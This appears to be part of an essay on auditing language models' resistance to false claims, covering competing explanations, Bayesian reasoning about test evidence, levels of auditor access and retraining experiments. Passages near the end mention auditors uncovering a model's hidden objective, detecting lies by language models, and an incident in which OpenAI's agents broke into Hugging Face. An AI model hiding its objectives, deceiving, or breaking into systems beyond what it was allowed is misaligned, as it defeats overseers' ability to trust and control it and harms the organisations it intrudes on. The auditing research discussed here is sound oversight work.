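| No exposure: the claims never reached the developer's raw text | Ask about newly invented falsehoods too, and score known copies of the real claims against similar text that the model can't have seen | The model rejects both kinds of falsehood equally often, and the copies score no better than the unseen text |
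| Filtering: the developer removed the claims | Search the data before and after filtering, and train matched models with and without the filter | The claims disappear at the filter, and the unfiltered model repeats them more often |
| Plentiful corrections in the pretraining text | Train a matched model with other text in place of the corrections | The repeat rate rises |
| Trained caution about sensational or disputed claims | Ask the base and post-trained versions about true claims that sound sensational | The post-trained version doubts many true claims that the base version accepts |
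| A habit of saying "false" | Ask about true claims of every kind, including dull ones | The model rejects many of those too |
| Hidden instructions from the developer | Run the same weights with an empty system prompt | The rejection rate falls |
| Undetected search | Ask about unpredictable events after the cutoff, then disconnect the model from the internet | It knows the events, and the rejection rate falls once it is offline |

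The 95 per cent figure can't choose among these explanations, and neither can a larger set of falsehoods. Bayes' rule shows why. To compare plentiful corrections with a habit of saying "false", one calculates

odds after the test = odds before × P(answers | corrections) / P(answers | habit).

If both kinds of model would reject 95 per cent of falsehoods, the fraction is 1 for every falsehood in the test, so even a thousand falsehoods would not change the odds. True claims are much more informative. Suppose a model that had learned from corrections would accept 90 per cent of them, and one with the habit would accept 20 per cent. Each true claim the model accepts multiplies the odds in favour of corrections by 4.5. If the answers are independent, five accepted claims multiply the odds by more than 1,800. This is the practical reason for measuring response bias along with the repeat rate.

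Suppose a tester downloads the model's weights and runs them offline with no system prompt. If the model still rejects 95 per cent of the false claims, neither search nor hidden instructions are needed to explain the score. If it also accepts 90 per cent of true claims that sound just as sensational, that rules out a habit of saying "false" and makes broad caution unlikely.

The tester then writes new falsehoods on the same subjects, and the model rejects 70 per cent of them. Older facts and plausibility can therefore explain much of the original score. The other 25 points need a cause specific to the well-known claims. If the model had never seen those claims, because the raw text lacked them or a filter removed them, it should treat them like the invented ones. The gap suggests that the model learned from corrections, which could have been in the pretraining text or the post-training examples.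 Asking the base model the same questions in the same format would help to show which.

The strength of this inference depends on how closely the invented falsehoods match the real ones. If the invented ones are more plausible, the gap could appear even without corrections in the training data. The list of explanations may also be incomplete, and several may operate at once. For example, a model trained on corrections and also trained to be cautious might score the same if either kind of training were removed.

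Outsiders have gained more new tools for testing exposure than for testing any other explanation. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes a test for whether a collection of texts was in a model's training data that needs only the model's written output. The paper evaluated the test on 11 base models with known training data, and the signal survived post-training in the models it checked. The test could help with closed assistants, though a result for a whole collection doesn't show whether a particular claim was in it.

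### What each level of access permits

Writers on auditing usually sort access to a model into a few types. In *Access Denied* (2025), black-box access lets an auditor send queries and read the output. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights, and fine-tune it. Grey-box access lies between the two. Outside-the-box access covers documents such as internal evaluations and descriptions of methods. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything.

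For resistance to false claims, a finer division is more useful.

| Access | What the tester can do | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Ask questions as an ordinary user | This product rejected 95 per cent of these claims on this date |
| Interface without tools | Switch search off, set the visible system prompt and sample many answers | The model resists without search, if the developer's description of the interface is accurate |
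| Open weights | Run the model offline with any prompt, read its activations and train it further | The resistance comes from the weights, and further training on certain text can change it |
| Checkpoints from each stage | Ask the same questions after each stage of training | The resistance appeared or grew during a particular stage |
| Open data | Count the claims and corrections at each stage | The model had the opportunity to learn from corrections |
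| Means to retrain | Change the text and train again | Removing these corrections raised this model's repeat rate by a measured amount |

These kinds of access don't always come in this order. Pythia, for example, has open pretraining data but no standard post-trained version. Some interfaces without tools provide more than written answers. If one returns the probability of each token in a text the tester supplies, the tester can look for signs that the text was in the training data, even without access to the weights. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on such probabilities. To find out what fine-tuning added, its method also requires the model as it was before fine-tuning.

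With an open model's weights, an outsider could run an experiment like the one on Llama 2, training the model further on articles about the laboratories and measuring how much its answers change. This would show how such articles can affect the model when they are added at the end of training, but not how similar articles affected it during the original pretraining.

A search of open training data can also miss the source of a belief. It finds text that states a claim or its correction, but a model may learn the belief from text that states neither. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports shifts of 14 to 23 points in six models on test items of a kind that the training examples did not cover. By analogy, a model might learn to distrust stories about secret laboratories from many posts by people who scoff at such stories. If none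 of those posts mentioned Ukraine, a search for the claim about laboratories there would miss them.

Retraining supports the strongest claim about cause, but one run with the corrections and one without are too few, because the repeat rate also varies by chance between runs. If it typically varies by 3 points between runs on identical text, three runs of each kind still leave a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±7 points on the difference. A commercial developer could hardly afford six full pretraining runs to test one set of claims, so the practical options are to use smaller models or to change only a late stage of training.

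Retraining can also validate tests that take less compute. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) is about whether a developer has removed data from a model. Its procedure first checks that the chosen test gives the right result on a model retrained without the data, and only then applies the test to other models. The same check would suit tests of resistance. If a test can't distinguish a small model trained with corrections from one trained without them, there is little reason to trust it on a large model whose training history is unknown.

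The value of more access to a model depends on what the auditor is testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries they could make and how large a program they could train to analyse the results. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals when estimating whether small classifiers treated two groups equally. Access to a single layer of activations was crucial for detecting lies by language models, but further layers added little.

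Those tasks concern what a model is doing now, while explaining how it came to do so depends more on training records. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the data, the game can't show which of them mattered.

Companies may refuse such access even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to address seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

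### What behavioural evidence can and can't support

Many decisions don't depend on why a model resists false claims. A school choosing a chatbot needs to know how often each product repeats them, but not whether the resistance comes from training or search. For that purpose, a test through the chat window is better than one on the raw weights, because it includes the search engine and the developer's instructions. To rank products, testers need to use the same questions, dates and scoring for each one, but they don't need to see the training data. They can also repeat the test whenever a company changes its model.

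Behavioural tests are also good at ruling out causes. If a chatbot rejects the laboratories claim with search on but repeats it with search off, its training did not provide sufficient protection. Such a result is easy to get and can spare researchers an expensive training experiment on the wrong hypothesis. Behavioural tests can occasionally establish a positive fact about training too, as when a model recites a long passage it could not have guessed.

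It is much harder to show from a pattern of answers that a specific part of training caused it. Released models usually differ in many ways, and collecting more answers doesn't change that. Choosing the best available explanation also depends on which alternatives the researchers thought of and could test. Outsiders know so little about post-training that they may never consider the correct explanation.

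One could object that this standard is too strict, since epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer by combining many kinds of imperfect evidence, without randomly assigning people to smoke. Waight and colleagues reason similarly, and their conclusion is more credible for it. But their case is persuasive largely because they went beyond the answers of commercial models. They also found the text in an open dataset and changed the training of a model they controlled. Most audits of false claims take neither step.
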